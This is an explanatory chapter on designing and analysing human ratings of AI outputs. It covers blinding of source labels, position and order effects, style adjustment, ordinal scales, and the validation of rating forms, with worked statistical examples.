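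Everyone then used their model for three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and turning strings of letters into funny phrases. Afterwards they rated the model again. Participants who had read about a better model lowered their ratings, and those who had read about a worse one raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, the statistical tests they list cover the gap before use and the changes afterwards, but not the remaining gap, so the evidence that the gap narrowed is stronger than the evidence that it persisted. A persistent gap would be striking because two-thirds of the participants who expected too much were using the weakest model in the range, and two-thirds of those who expected too little were using the strongest.

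The researchers also tested three possible predictors of the change in each person's ratings: the quality of the work the person and the model had produced together, whether the model had met the person's expectations, and how much more confident the person had become in working with it. The table shows how many standard deviations the ratings moved when each predictor rose by one standard deviation.

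| Predictor | Usefulness and ease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither estimate of the page's effect on quality differs significantly from zero. The quality of the work did depend on which model people really had.

The experiment doesn't quite show that users ignore performance. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average scores human raters gave a sample of it. For work done with the GPT models, the correlation was 0.18. The human raters agreed with one another about as weakly as they did with GPT-5 overall. Noisy scores pull a measured relationship towards zero, although these were good enough to tell stronger models from weaker ones. A change in a rating is also different from the rating itself, because a user who expects an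 excellent model and gets one will do good work and have no reason to change her rating. Changes in ratings and reports about expectations also partly overlap, because saying that a model exceeded expectations is close to saying that one's rating of it rose. Morabito and colleagues regard the two measures as distinct, since participants answered them at different times and on different scales.

The human raters in that check were only partly blinded. They didn't know which model had produced the work, what its user had read, or how GPT-5 had scored it, but they belonged to the researchers' lab and knew the project's general aims.

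Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone who collects users' ratings either hide the model's name or measure users' expectations beforehand and adjust for them. This advice holds up even though their participants were American crowdworkers in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect wears off after months of daily use.

### The same text under a different label

A similar design can isolate the effect of knowing that an AI wrote something. Researchers keep the text the same, change the stated author, and compare the ratings. Recent results range from no detectable effect to a fairly large one.

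Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, independently varied who wrote a piece of advice and who raters were told had written it. The advice was for a friend facing a break-up, and half was by human writers and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, advice labelled as AI scored about 0.17 points lower on a five-point quality scale, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall the stated author, so the researchers excluded them and ran a second experiment with the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered the average from 3.91 to 3.60 (d = 0.26).

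The true author affected ratings more than the label did. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 and the human advice 3.46, whatever the label. In an unblinded comparison with honest labels, GPT-4's advice would have lost about 0.31 points relative to the human advice, reducing its lead from 0.59 to about 0.28. GPT-4 would still have won, but a system with a lead of 0.2 points would have lost.

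Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of bylines on ratings of fiction. They gave each of 254 readers one of two very short stories by Claude, with a human byline, an AI byline or none. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human byline, 4.52 with the AI byline and 4.37 with none. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.6 points for the difference between the human and AI bylines, so the true penalty for an AI byline could be over half a point or nothing at all. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the stories with an AI byline, while AI enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance.

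The null result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* is more informative. AI-written messages about public policies moved readers' support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Readers who saw an AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw a human label, with a confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. Nearly 95% of readers who saw the AI label believed it, so a failure to notice the label can't alone explain the null result.

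Other experiments found more clearly that an AI label lowered ratings. In *Human or machine?*, participants scored translations under both labels and gave those labelled as AI 12.35 out of 15, compared with 13.67 for those labelled as human (d = 0.65). *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that students considered exam questions less relevant and less well worded when the label named ChatGPT, though all the averages were between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7.

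*The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared how people and AI judges chose between human and GPT-4 passages with correct and swapped labels. People chose the AI's passage more often when it was labelled as human. The effect size was 0.28 on a scale for comparing percentages, equivalent to a rise from about 43% to 57%. For AI judges it was 0.70, equivalent to 33% rising to 67%, so replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the need for blinding.

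One possible reason for the mixed results is that only some raters believed they were seeing both human and AI work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. An AI label lowered trust only when participants believed that the set contained both human and AI profiles. The penalties for the translations and the literary passages also came from raters who saw both labels, whereas the null results for the stories and the policy messages came from people who saw one label or none. These experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, and the second advice experiment found a penalty with a single label. But a study that compares chatbots with physicians does show raters both human and AI work, which is a good reason to hide the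 source.

### When raters can tell anyway

Removing the names doesn't help much if raters can recognise the source from the writing. A rater who has used chatbots will guess which reply to the ibuprofen question came from one if it has headings, bullet points and 400 words, while a busy doctor's has two sentences and a typo.

Organisers can check by asking raters to guess the source after they have finished rating. (Asking earlier would make them think about it while they rate.) Suppose half the replies come from each source and raters guess 65% of them correctly. If they recognise a share k of the replies and toss a coin for the rest, then

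correct guesses = k + (1 − k)/2

and k is 30%. If the full effect of a label is 0.31 points, as in the second advice experiment, recognition on this scale would leave a bias of about 0.09 points. The model is crude, because most raters have suspicions rather than certainty. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), most participants formed a hunch about which of two scientific texts an AI had reworked, but they weren't very sure of it.

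Raters' guesses about which outputs came from an AI can also be wrong. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), raters attributed 42% of the human-written descriptions to an AI, although none of the descriptions in the set came from an AI alone. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found a more systematic mistake: participants tended to assume that the more readable text in a pair was the human one, yet they considered the AI's text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Participants who received feedback on their guesses partly unlearned this assumption, so blinding may get harder as raters gain experience with AI writing.

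It would be the same mistake to treat the difference in scores between raters who guessed "AI" and those who guessed "human" as bias. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the unlabelled pictures they like to human artists. If liking a work leads people to guess that a human made it, the two groups' scores will differ even when beliefs about the source have no influence on ratings. The overall share of correct guesses is safer to use, since it shows whether raters could tell the source from the outputs.

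If raters could identify the source, organisers can *restyle* the outputs to remove clues. They might remove the formatting, set a common word limit, or have an editor rewrite every reply in one house style. Restyling can also alter the substance. An editor who shortens the chatbot's reply may cut the line about seeing a doctor, and one who tidies the physician's reply may make it clearer than it was. Someone therefore has to compare the restyled replies with the originals. If raters are supposed to judge clarity, restyling removes part of what they should be judging.

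Leaderboards have too many outputs to rewrite, so some adjust the votes statistically. Chatbot Arena has offered such a *style control*, covering length and formatting, since 2024. In a simplified version for length alone, let p be the probability that model A beats model B, and let

ln(p / (1 − p)) = q + γd

where d is the difference in length between the two replies divided by their total length, γ is the pull of length on voters, and q is A's advantage when the replies are equally long. Software estimates γ from votes on many pairs of models. Suppose that A wins 60% of its votes against B with replies of 500 words to B's 300. Then d is 200/800, or 0.25, and the left-hand side is 0.405. If γ is 1.2, length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

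The adjusted figure estimates how A would do if voters saw replies of equal length, assuming that length affects votes equally in every comparison. It can overcorrect, because a reply that is longer because it explains the kidney risk deserves its extra votes, but the formula treats that explanation the same as padding. The adjustment can also miss features that nobody measured, such as the assertive tone that went with higher quality scores in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Publishing both the raw and the adjusted rankings at least shows which models depend on style.

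### AI and human peer reviews compared blind

King and Worthington (2026) used several of these safeguards together in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, to test whether an AI could review research papers as usefully as experts. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write constructive comments on faculty members' drafts. The collection contains 134 reviews of 124 papers, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review from the same guidelines the experts had received and another from a purpose-built prompt with access to web search.

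GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without knowing who had written them. King and Worthington chose a judge from another company so that it would not be scoring a related model's work. Before it saw either review, the judge decided which topics were relevant to the paper, so that it would not give a verdict on irrelevant ones, such as figures in a paper that had none. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judge compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. If the judge simply favoured whichever review came first, neither would win.

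The AI reviews ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the topic. GPT-5.5 had only the two reviews when it ranked them overall, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the full paper included. The AI review still ranked higher at least 132 of 134 times.

An AI judge might favour AI reviews because it likes the way AIs write. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage after the rewriting, and also when only reviews of similar length were compared. Polish or length is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though a judge could still prefer the kinds of points that AIs tend to raise. The researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the papers and found that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third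 of the human rate, which is harder to attribute to the judge's taste.

As a human check, three former journal editors each judged the same ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, and they picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner notes that the editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI. This is stronger blinding than hiding only which review it was, because raters seem to become suspicious when they know that some reviews come from an AI.

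However, the 30 judgments cover only ten pairs. The human reviews got four votes, enough for a majority in at most two pairs, so the AI reviews won at least eight. If they won all ten, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance would be 0.002. If they won eight, it would be 0.11, which most researchers wouldn't consider significant. The editors' verdict supports the AI judge's but isn't enough to establish the conclusion on its own.

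*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) summarises other criticisms. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, the AI judge compared the reviews on dimensions that an AI had generated, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The last point is about the judge rather than the blinding. An editor can recognise a thorough, well-organised review in any field, but may not know that specialists settled its main objection years ago. King and Worthington also point out that they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

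### Left and right, first and second

Raters who compare two outputs side by side may favour one side of the screen. Suppose raters choose the left reply 55% of the time when both are equally good. If the organisers always put chatbot A on the left, it will win about 550 of 1,000 comparisons against an equally good chatbot B. If raters had no preference for either side, A would win 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so its 550 wins would look highly significant.

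The remedy is to *randomise* the side separately for each comparison. A then wins 55% of comparisons when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right, which averages to 50%. In a small study, the split between sides can still be uneven. With 20 comparisons, in about one study in nine, one of the chatbots will be on the left at least 14 times. *Counterbalancing* avoids this by putting each chatbot on the left exactly ten times and randomising only which ten.

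Randomising the sides prevents a false winner, but careless clicking still makes systems look slightly more alike than they are. A 55% lean to the left could arise because a tenth of the raters always click on the left and the rest choose fairly. Suppose the fair raters prefer chatbot A 70% of the time. Once the sides are random, the careless tenth splits its votes evenly between the chatbots, so A's measured win rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 70%, or 68%. Organisers who record the side can estimate the lean, and they can identify careless raters by including pairs in which one reply is obviously worse.

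The order in which raters see outputs also affects their ratings, because raters get tired and a mediocre reply looks better after a terrible one. Varying the order of tasks helps too. Morabito and colleagues gave everyone their three tasks in the same order, and the page had its largest effect on people's behaviour in the last one, the funny phrases. This may be because that task was the most open-ended or because the effect had built up over the session, and we can't tell which when the order is fixed.

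The most persistent problem is *carry-over*, in which one output changes how a rater sees the next. Suppose a patient rates two replies about ibuprofen, only one of which includes the kidney warning. She gives the reply with the warning 4.5 whether she reads it first or second. She also gives the other reply 4.5 if she reads it first, but only 3 if she reads it second, because by then she knows what is missing.

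Counterbalancing would have half the patients read the replies in each order. The reply without the warning would then average 3.75, and the gap between the replies would be 0.75 points. But neither informed nor uninformed patients see a gap of that size. Patients who have read only one reply rate it equally highly whichever one it is, and patients who have learned about the risk rate the replies 1.5 points apart. Averaging over both orders cancels carry-over only when each output affects ratings of the other equally, and here patients learn about the risk from only one of the replies.

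To learn what uninformed patients think, the organisers should analyse only the first reply each patient rated, or give each patient just one. To learn what informed patients think, they should explain the risk to everyone before the rating starts. An AI judge can compare the same pair in both orders without remembering the first comparison, so King and Worthington could require a win in both. People remember the pair, so organisers usually have to vary the order between raters instead.

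### Locking the overall choice before the details

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. A rater who has just scored a reply on accuracy, tone and completeness may base her overall rating on those scores, even if she would otherwise have judged the reply mostly on something else.

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, designed their rating form to prevent this. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages compared seven text-to-speech systems in over 120,000 pairs. Raters saw the text, heard two anonymous recordings in random order, and had to choose one of them, "both good" or "both bad". The software locked that choice before revealing six further questions about the recordings, on qualities such as clear pronunciation, expressiveness and background noise. Where systems offered several voices, the researchers compared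 only voices of the same gender, so that a preference for male or female voices wouldn't be mistaken for a preference between systems.

Anand and colleagues then trained a program to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers. It was right 86.1% of the time on languages it had not seen in training. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions. Noise and skipped or invented words contributed least, which they attribute to the systems performing similarly in these areas, which gave raters few differences to judge.

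Locking stops raters from revising their overall choice after they see the detailed questions, but that choice can still influence their detailed ratings. A rater who has chosen recording A may then rate it as more expressive, clearer and livelier, partly to be consistent. Anand and colleagues describe the detailed ratings as independent, which seems too strong, and the 86.1% may partly reflect raters justifying a choice they could no longer change. Having a random half of the raters answer the detailed questions first, or having different people answer them, would show how much the overall choice affects the detailed ratings.

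The better order depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. To capture a listener's spontaneous preference, raters should make the overall choice first. When the ratings concern the safety of medical advice, there is a stronger case for having raters check for critical errors before they form an overall view, because a fluent reply makes a good first impression even if it omits an important risk.

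### When raters should know the source

The source of an output is sometimes relevant to the quality being rated, but blinding assumes it is not. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. If an image shows an event that never happened, people are right to believe it less, but blinded raters judging how convincing such images look would give the most deceptive one the highest score.

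In the advice experiments, Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed to have experienced emotions or situations similar to those of the person seeking advice. In the second experiment, the true author made no significant difference to the answers, but the AI label lowered the average from 3.41 to 3.08. It would be odd to call that a bias, because whether the writer is a program is directly relevant to the question.

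With fiction, it is harder to say whether a byline's influence on ratings is an error. Todasco and Cesare's readers estimated that the same story had taken 148 minutes to write when it had a human byline and 6 minutes when it had an AI one, and readers who gave higher estimates tended to enjoy the story more. Someone who values a story partly for the effort another person put into it isn't making a mistake, but a publisher comparing two drafts may want to know how readers judge them without seeing a byline.

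Knowing the source can also make experts better at finding errors. A pharmacist who knows that a chatbot wrote a reply might check whether the studies it cites exist, which she might not think to do for a colleague's letter. If organisers tell raters to check the citations in every reply, they can keep this benefit without revealing the source.

In practice, patients will know they are talking to a chatbot, and in many places the law will require someone to tell them. Blind ratings therefore can't predict how they will receive its advice. The organisers of the ibuprofen study could collect both blind and labelled ratings by having each patient rate a reply blind, locking that score, and then revealing the source and asking again. Since patients may change their second score simply because they think the organisers expect it, a separate group should see the label from the start. The hospital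 can then use the blind scores to choose between chatbots and the labelled scores to estimate whether patients will trust the one it picks.

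## What an ordinal usefulness scale can and cannot show

After reading the ibuprofen reply, each patient ticks one of five boxes, from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). The boxes form an *ordinal scale*. A 4 is better than a 3, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, 82 of 147 studies used ordinal scales.

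### From a judgement to a box

Statisticians often assume that the patient has a continuous sense of how useful the reply is, and that she applies four *thresholds* to turn it into one of five ratings. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the gaps between thresholds may be uneven, because someone may move easily from 3 to 4 but reserve 5 for something exceptional. Thresholds also differ between people. Two patients may find the reply equally useful, but one ticks 5 because it answered her question and the other ticks 4 because he never gives full marks.

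The *cumulative logit model* expresses this idea as an equation. If Y is the rating, t_k is the threshold between box k and the next box up, and q is the quality of the reply as raters perceive it, then

P(Y ≤ k) = logistic(t_k − q), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A higher quality q makes low ratings less likely. Software estimates the thresholds and the qualities together from all the ratings. The table shows the model's predictions for two replies, using invented thresholds of −3, −2, −0.5 and 1.5.

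| Rating | Reply without the kidney warning (q = 0) | Reply with it (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 26% | 13% |
| 4 | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 18% | 38% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of a 5 are 0.22 for the first reply and 0.61 for the second, which is 2.7 times as high. The odds of a 4 or 5 are 1.65 for the first reply and 4.5 for the second, also 2.7 times as high. The standard model assumes that this *odds ratio* is the same at every threshold.

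In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), raters scored from 1 to 5 how well labels written by an AI or by people fitted concepts inside a language model. The odds ratio was 2.38, meaning that the odds of a rating above any given threshold were 2.38 times as high for an AI label as for a human one. Human labels got a 4 or 5 in 63% of ratings, which is odds of 1.7. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of about 4.05, or 80%, close to the 79% of ratings in which AI labels got a 4 or 5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 1.23 to 4.01.

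Ordinal models usually include a term for each rater, which moves all of that person's thresholds up or down together. This accounts for a rater who is harsh throughout, but not for one who avoids both ends of the scale. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) used such a model to compare ratings of AI and therapists' answers, but first subtracted one rating from the other, which gave differences from −4 to 4. Subtraction treats a fall from 5 to 4 as equal to a fall from 2 to 1, an assumption that ordinal models are designed to avoid.

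### When the average picks the wrong reply

Suppose four patients all give reply A a 3, and give reply B a 1, a 2, a 5 and another 5. A averages 3 and B averages 3.25, so B looks better. But the numbers only label the boxes in order. If the organisers recode the five boxes as 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4, the order of the boxes and the patients' choices stay the same, but B's average falls to 2.25 while A's remains 3, so A now looks better.

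The usual coding treats all steps as equal, while the new one counts the step from the second box to the third four times as much as the step from the fourth to the fifth. The new coding may well be closer to the truth for medical advice, but we can't tell from the ratings.

Whether a result depends on the coding is easy to check, because an average equals the score for the lowest box plus an amount for each threshold between boxes. That amount is the gap between the scores on either side of the threshold, multiplied by the share of ratings above it.

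| Share of ratings | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 100% | 75% |
| Above 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Above 3 | 0% | 50% |
| Above 4 | 0% | 50% |

A leads at the two lower thresholds and B at the two upper ones, so which reply wins depends on the size of the gaps between scale points. A reply that led at every threshold would win under any coding that kept the order. The standard cumulative model can't describe A and B because it shifts the shares at all thresholds in the same direction. It needs an extra term that lets the ratings of one reply spread more widely than those of the other.

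Reversals also occur in real data. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) compares the ratings of two films. One film comes out ahead when the analysis treats ratings as evenly spaced numbers, but the other comes out ahead under an ordinal model, which fits the data much better. Liddell and Kruschke, who wrote the paper, warn that no check within an analysis that assumes even spacing is sure to reveal the problem.

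*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows that average ratings can rank two systems in the wrong order even when the steps on the scale are equal. For example, a rater might sense usefulness on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and round up to a whole number. If she senses a usefulness of 2.9 for each of chatbot A's two replies, she rates them 3 and 3. If she senses 2.1 and 3.1 for chatbot B's, she rates them 3 and 4. B wins by 3.5 to 3, although A's replies are better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6. Rounding can cause a reversal only when the true averages are less than a point apart, but good systems often are that close.

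Researchers use averages and similar methods anyway. Syiem and Velloso found that, in 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal distances between adjacent ratings. These included 61 uses of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes this assumption because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. Many people consider the test safe because it doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution. Only ten analyses used a cumulative model.

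The best argument for averages is that people understand them. "Half a point higher out of five" needs no explanation, whereas an odds ratio usually does. Averages also often lead to the same conclusion as ordinal models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how a comment's stated source affects people's view of its logic, reached the same main conclusions with ordinal models. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), ordinal models supported the direction of the differences in experts' scores for AI counselling. These checks are reassuring, but they are not a fair sample, because researchers whose ordinal model overturned their result might have reported only the ordinal result.

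Averages are safest when the difference between the systems is large, their ratings are spread about equally, and few ratings are at either end of the scale. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, checked for skew and for ratings bunched at the ends before relying on a linear model. Its quality ratings looked suitable, but its ratings of understanding were less so, with up to 37% of them at the top of the scale. Averaging is also easier to defend for a total of several related questions than for a single question, which is how usefulness is often rated. Syiem and Velloso describe a long-running dispute about totals, but say researchers largely agree that a single question shouldn't be analysed as if the steps on its scale were even.

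Averaging can hide disagreement within one group of raters, just as it can between patients and specialists. In an example from *LLM-Rubric* (2025), one judge disagrees with a statement and another strongly agrees, so their average on a four-point scale is "agree". Organisers can publish the average for convenience as long as they also publish how many raters chose each score, because a hospital choosing a chatbot will want to know how many patients ticked 1 or 2.

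### What people mean by "useful"

A better statistical model doesn't show what people had in mind when they chose a rating. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, with 191 caregivers of children in the United States. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer 40 questions about childhood infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read two replies to each of three questions and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction.

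The caregivers rated the importance of each quality before they saw any replies, and over 80% put accuracy and credibility in the top two levels. Huang and colleagues then used a cumulative model to see which ratings were associated with higher satisfaction.

| Quality | Odds ratio for one extra point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
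| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

Under the model, a caregiver with a 50% chance of being fully satisfied with a reply would have a 72% chance if she rated it one point higher for usefulness and the same on everything else.

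The order of the qualities is less certain than it looks in the table. Usefulness has an odds ratio 1.4 times that of accuracy. If the two estimates were independent, which they aren't quite, the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 0.96 to 2.03. This interval includes 1, so usefulness may matter no more than accuracy.

Huang and colleagues call usefulness the strongest "driver" of satisfaction, but the same person gave both ratings, probably within a minute or so. A caregiver who likes a reply may rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Suppose each rating is the sum of a separate judgement with variance s and a general impression of the reply with variance h. Two qualities that have nothing to do with each other will then have a correlation of

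h / (h + s)

If the general impression accounts for half the variance, the correlation is 0.5. The researchers' model allows for caregivers who rate every reply generously, but that can't remove a halo effect on a particular reply.

The two questions also overlap in meaning. The survey defined usefulness as how useful the reply was in answering the question, for example by guiding next steps. It would be odd for a caregiver to rate a reply very useful in this sense and also say she was dissatisfied with it. Some of the 2.53 may therefore come from asking nearly the same question twice.

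The result also doesn't show that caregivers were wrong about the importance of accuracy. They could rate only how accurate a reply seemed, and the researchers had dropped qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as possible harm. Every quality had a median rating of 4, so the caregivers saw few replies they thought were wrong. Someone may care a lot about accuracy and still choose between two replies that both seem accurate on other grounds.

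Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment in which half the replies include an added line about when to call a doctor. If only the usefulness ratings rose, caregivers would be responding to the line itself, but if the warmth and accuracy ratings rose too, a halo effect would be more likely. Researchers could also collect ratings of each quality in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that this weakens the correlations between qualities, though it costs more.

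The caregivers' comments show more clearly what they wanted. Of the 415 negative comments, 120 complained that a reply was too long and 116 that it lacked detail. These complaints are compatible because people who asked for more detail often wanted something specific, such as what to do next, where the information came from or the reason for a recommendation. Empathy had the lowest average rating, at 3.77, and caregivers disagreed about it most. Some found it comforting, while 18 didn't want a chatbot to express any.

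### Testing a rating form before using it

A single question about usefulness leaves raters to decide what "useful" covers. PDSQI-9, a form physicians use to score AI summaries of a patient's earlier medical notes, asks nine narrower questions instead. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how the form's developers built and tested it, and is a good guide to what validating a form involves.

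Nine people, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, began by adapting an established form for rating notes that physicians write themselves. They dropped two items and added two, one on citations and one on stigmatising language. Three senior physicians then tried out the form, and the group revised it until all three agreed on the wording. Most items have a description for every point on the scale. A summary gets a 3 for usefulness if its content is relevant but too detailed or not detailed enough, and a 5 if it contains nothing irrelevant and has the right level of detail.

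The developers needed both good and bad summaries to test whether the form could separate them. They had three AI models summarise the notes of 200 patients and told the models to introduce errors, such as omissions and invented facts, into many of the summaries. Five junior and two senior physicians trained on worked examples, practised, and completed 779 evaluations. The junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes per evaluation. Scores averaged over several raters were fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867.

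The next test was *internal consistency*, or how closely the items on a form move together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Cronbach's alpha is near 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that always rise and fall together. The developers report 0.879 and conclude that the items measure a common quality. That value is hard to reconcile with their factor analysis of the eight five-point items, which gives a largest eigenvalue of 2.648. The largest eigenvalue would be 1 if the items were unrelated and 8 if they were identical. With eight items and an eigenvalue of 2.648, alpha can't exceed 8/7 × (1 − 1/2.648), or 0.71, on the same data. The developers also list an alpha for each item. A single item has no other items to be consistent with, so those alphas must measure consistency across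 raters, and the 0.879 may too.

A lower alpha wouldn't be a flaw. An accurate summary can be long-winded, so the items on accuracy and brevity need not correlate. A very high alpha could be a warning sign, because a halo effect would produce one.

*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between items. The developers chose four, which together explained 58% of the variance. Citations, organisation and brevity shared one factor, while clarity, accuracy and thoroughness each had a largely separate one. Usefulness was split between the shared factor (a loading of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) and thoroughness (0.39), with no reported loading on accuracy. The physicians' usefulness scores were therefore little guide to whether a summary was true. The physicians aren't at fault, because the descriptions for that item mention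 only relevance and detail. But a hospital that kept only the usefulness item to save time could choose a system whose summaries are relevant and well organised but false.

The final test was whether the form could distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from error-free instructions scored significantly higher than those that two weaker models wrote when instructed to make mistakes (p < 0.001). A form that failed this test would be useless, but it is easy to pass because the two sets differed in so many ways. A harder test would be to delete one allergy from a good summary and see whether the thoroughness score fell while the organisation score stayed the same. The developers also didn't test whether physicians make better decisions with highly rated summaries.

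### Scale length, worded points and level of detail

More points on a scale don't necessarily give better information. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The reliability of their average scores hardly changed, at 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. This suggests that the range of numbers makes little difference, but because the students could use fractions on every scale, the experiment doesn't show whether a scale with only a few possible scores works as well as one with many.

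Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, merged a five-point scale into three points after collecting physicians' ratings of health answers. They found that separating "agree" from "partially agree" made the ratings less consistent and added nothing useful. Merging is harmless for judging whether an answer is acceptable, but it is a poor choice when most answers are good and the organisers want to know which are excellent.

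In that situation, a scale can run out of room at the top, which researchers call a *ceiling effect*. With the thresholds from the earlier table, raising q from 0 to 1 lifts the average rating from 3.64 to 4.13, but an equal improvement from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 4.78 to 4.91. On PDSQI-9, no summary got a 1 for clarity, the median was 5, and the reliability of the scores was 0.50, the lowest of any item. This doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because when nearly all summaries are clear, the small differences between ratings are mostly noise.

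Huang and colleagues suspect that their five-point scale had this problem and suggest trying more points. More points would help if caregivers could tell a good reply from an excellent one but had no way to record the difference. Otherwise, it would be better to make the top rating harder to earn, for example by requiring a reply to include what to do next, when to seek help and why.

Descriptions or examples also help raters use the scale in the same way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky favour a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, because it avoids rounding. But one person may put everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, so they want raters to agree on what the best and worst outputs look like. Organisers of the ibuprofen study could show every patient a dangerous reply as an example of a 1 and a pharmacist's answer as an example of a 5. Choosing examples is harder for stories,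 which can be excellent in many different ways, and any example may lead raters to favour outputs that resemble it.

Organisers must also decide whether people rate a whole answer or one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues had six physicians do both for 300 answers by physicians, GPT-4 and a Llama model. The table shows how much the physicians agreed beyond chance, with ratings merged into a three-point scale.

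| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can judge whether one sentence is correct without reading the rest closely, but relevance depends on the whole answer. Rating up to six sentences individually took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six and took about half the time.

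Judging single sentences instead of whole answers changed the scores as well as the agreement. The physicians' correctness score rose from 0.78 to 0.99 out of 1, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters of whole answers had mistaken length for correctness, since the physicians wrote less. That is plausible, but those raters may also have marked down short answers for what they left out. Raters can't find a missing kidney warning by checking whether each sentence is true. For example, "A short course is fine for most people" is correct but is dangerous advice for this woman.

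### Ratings and pairwise choices

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of thresholds. A patient who never gives a 5 can still say which of two replies she prefers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount a 2007 machine translation study in which raters worked faster and agreed more when they ranked outputs than when they scored them on a Likert scale. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 3 for three systems to 45 for ten. *Best-worst scaling* saves effort by asking a rater to pick the best and worst of a small set. With four replies, those two choices give the order of five of the six pairs.

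To turn choices into a ranking, analysts often use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each system a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = logistic(a − b)

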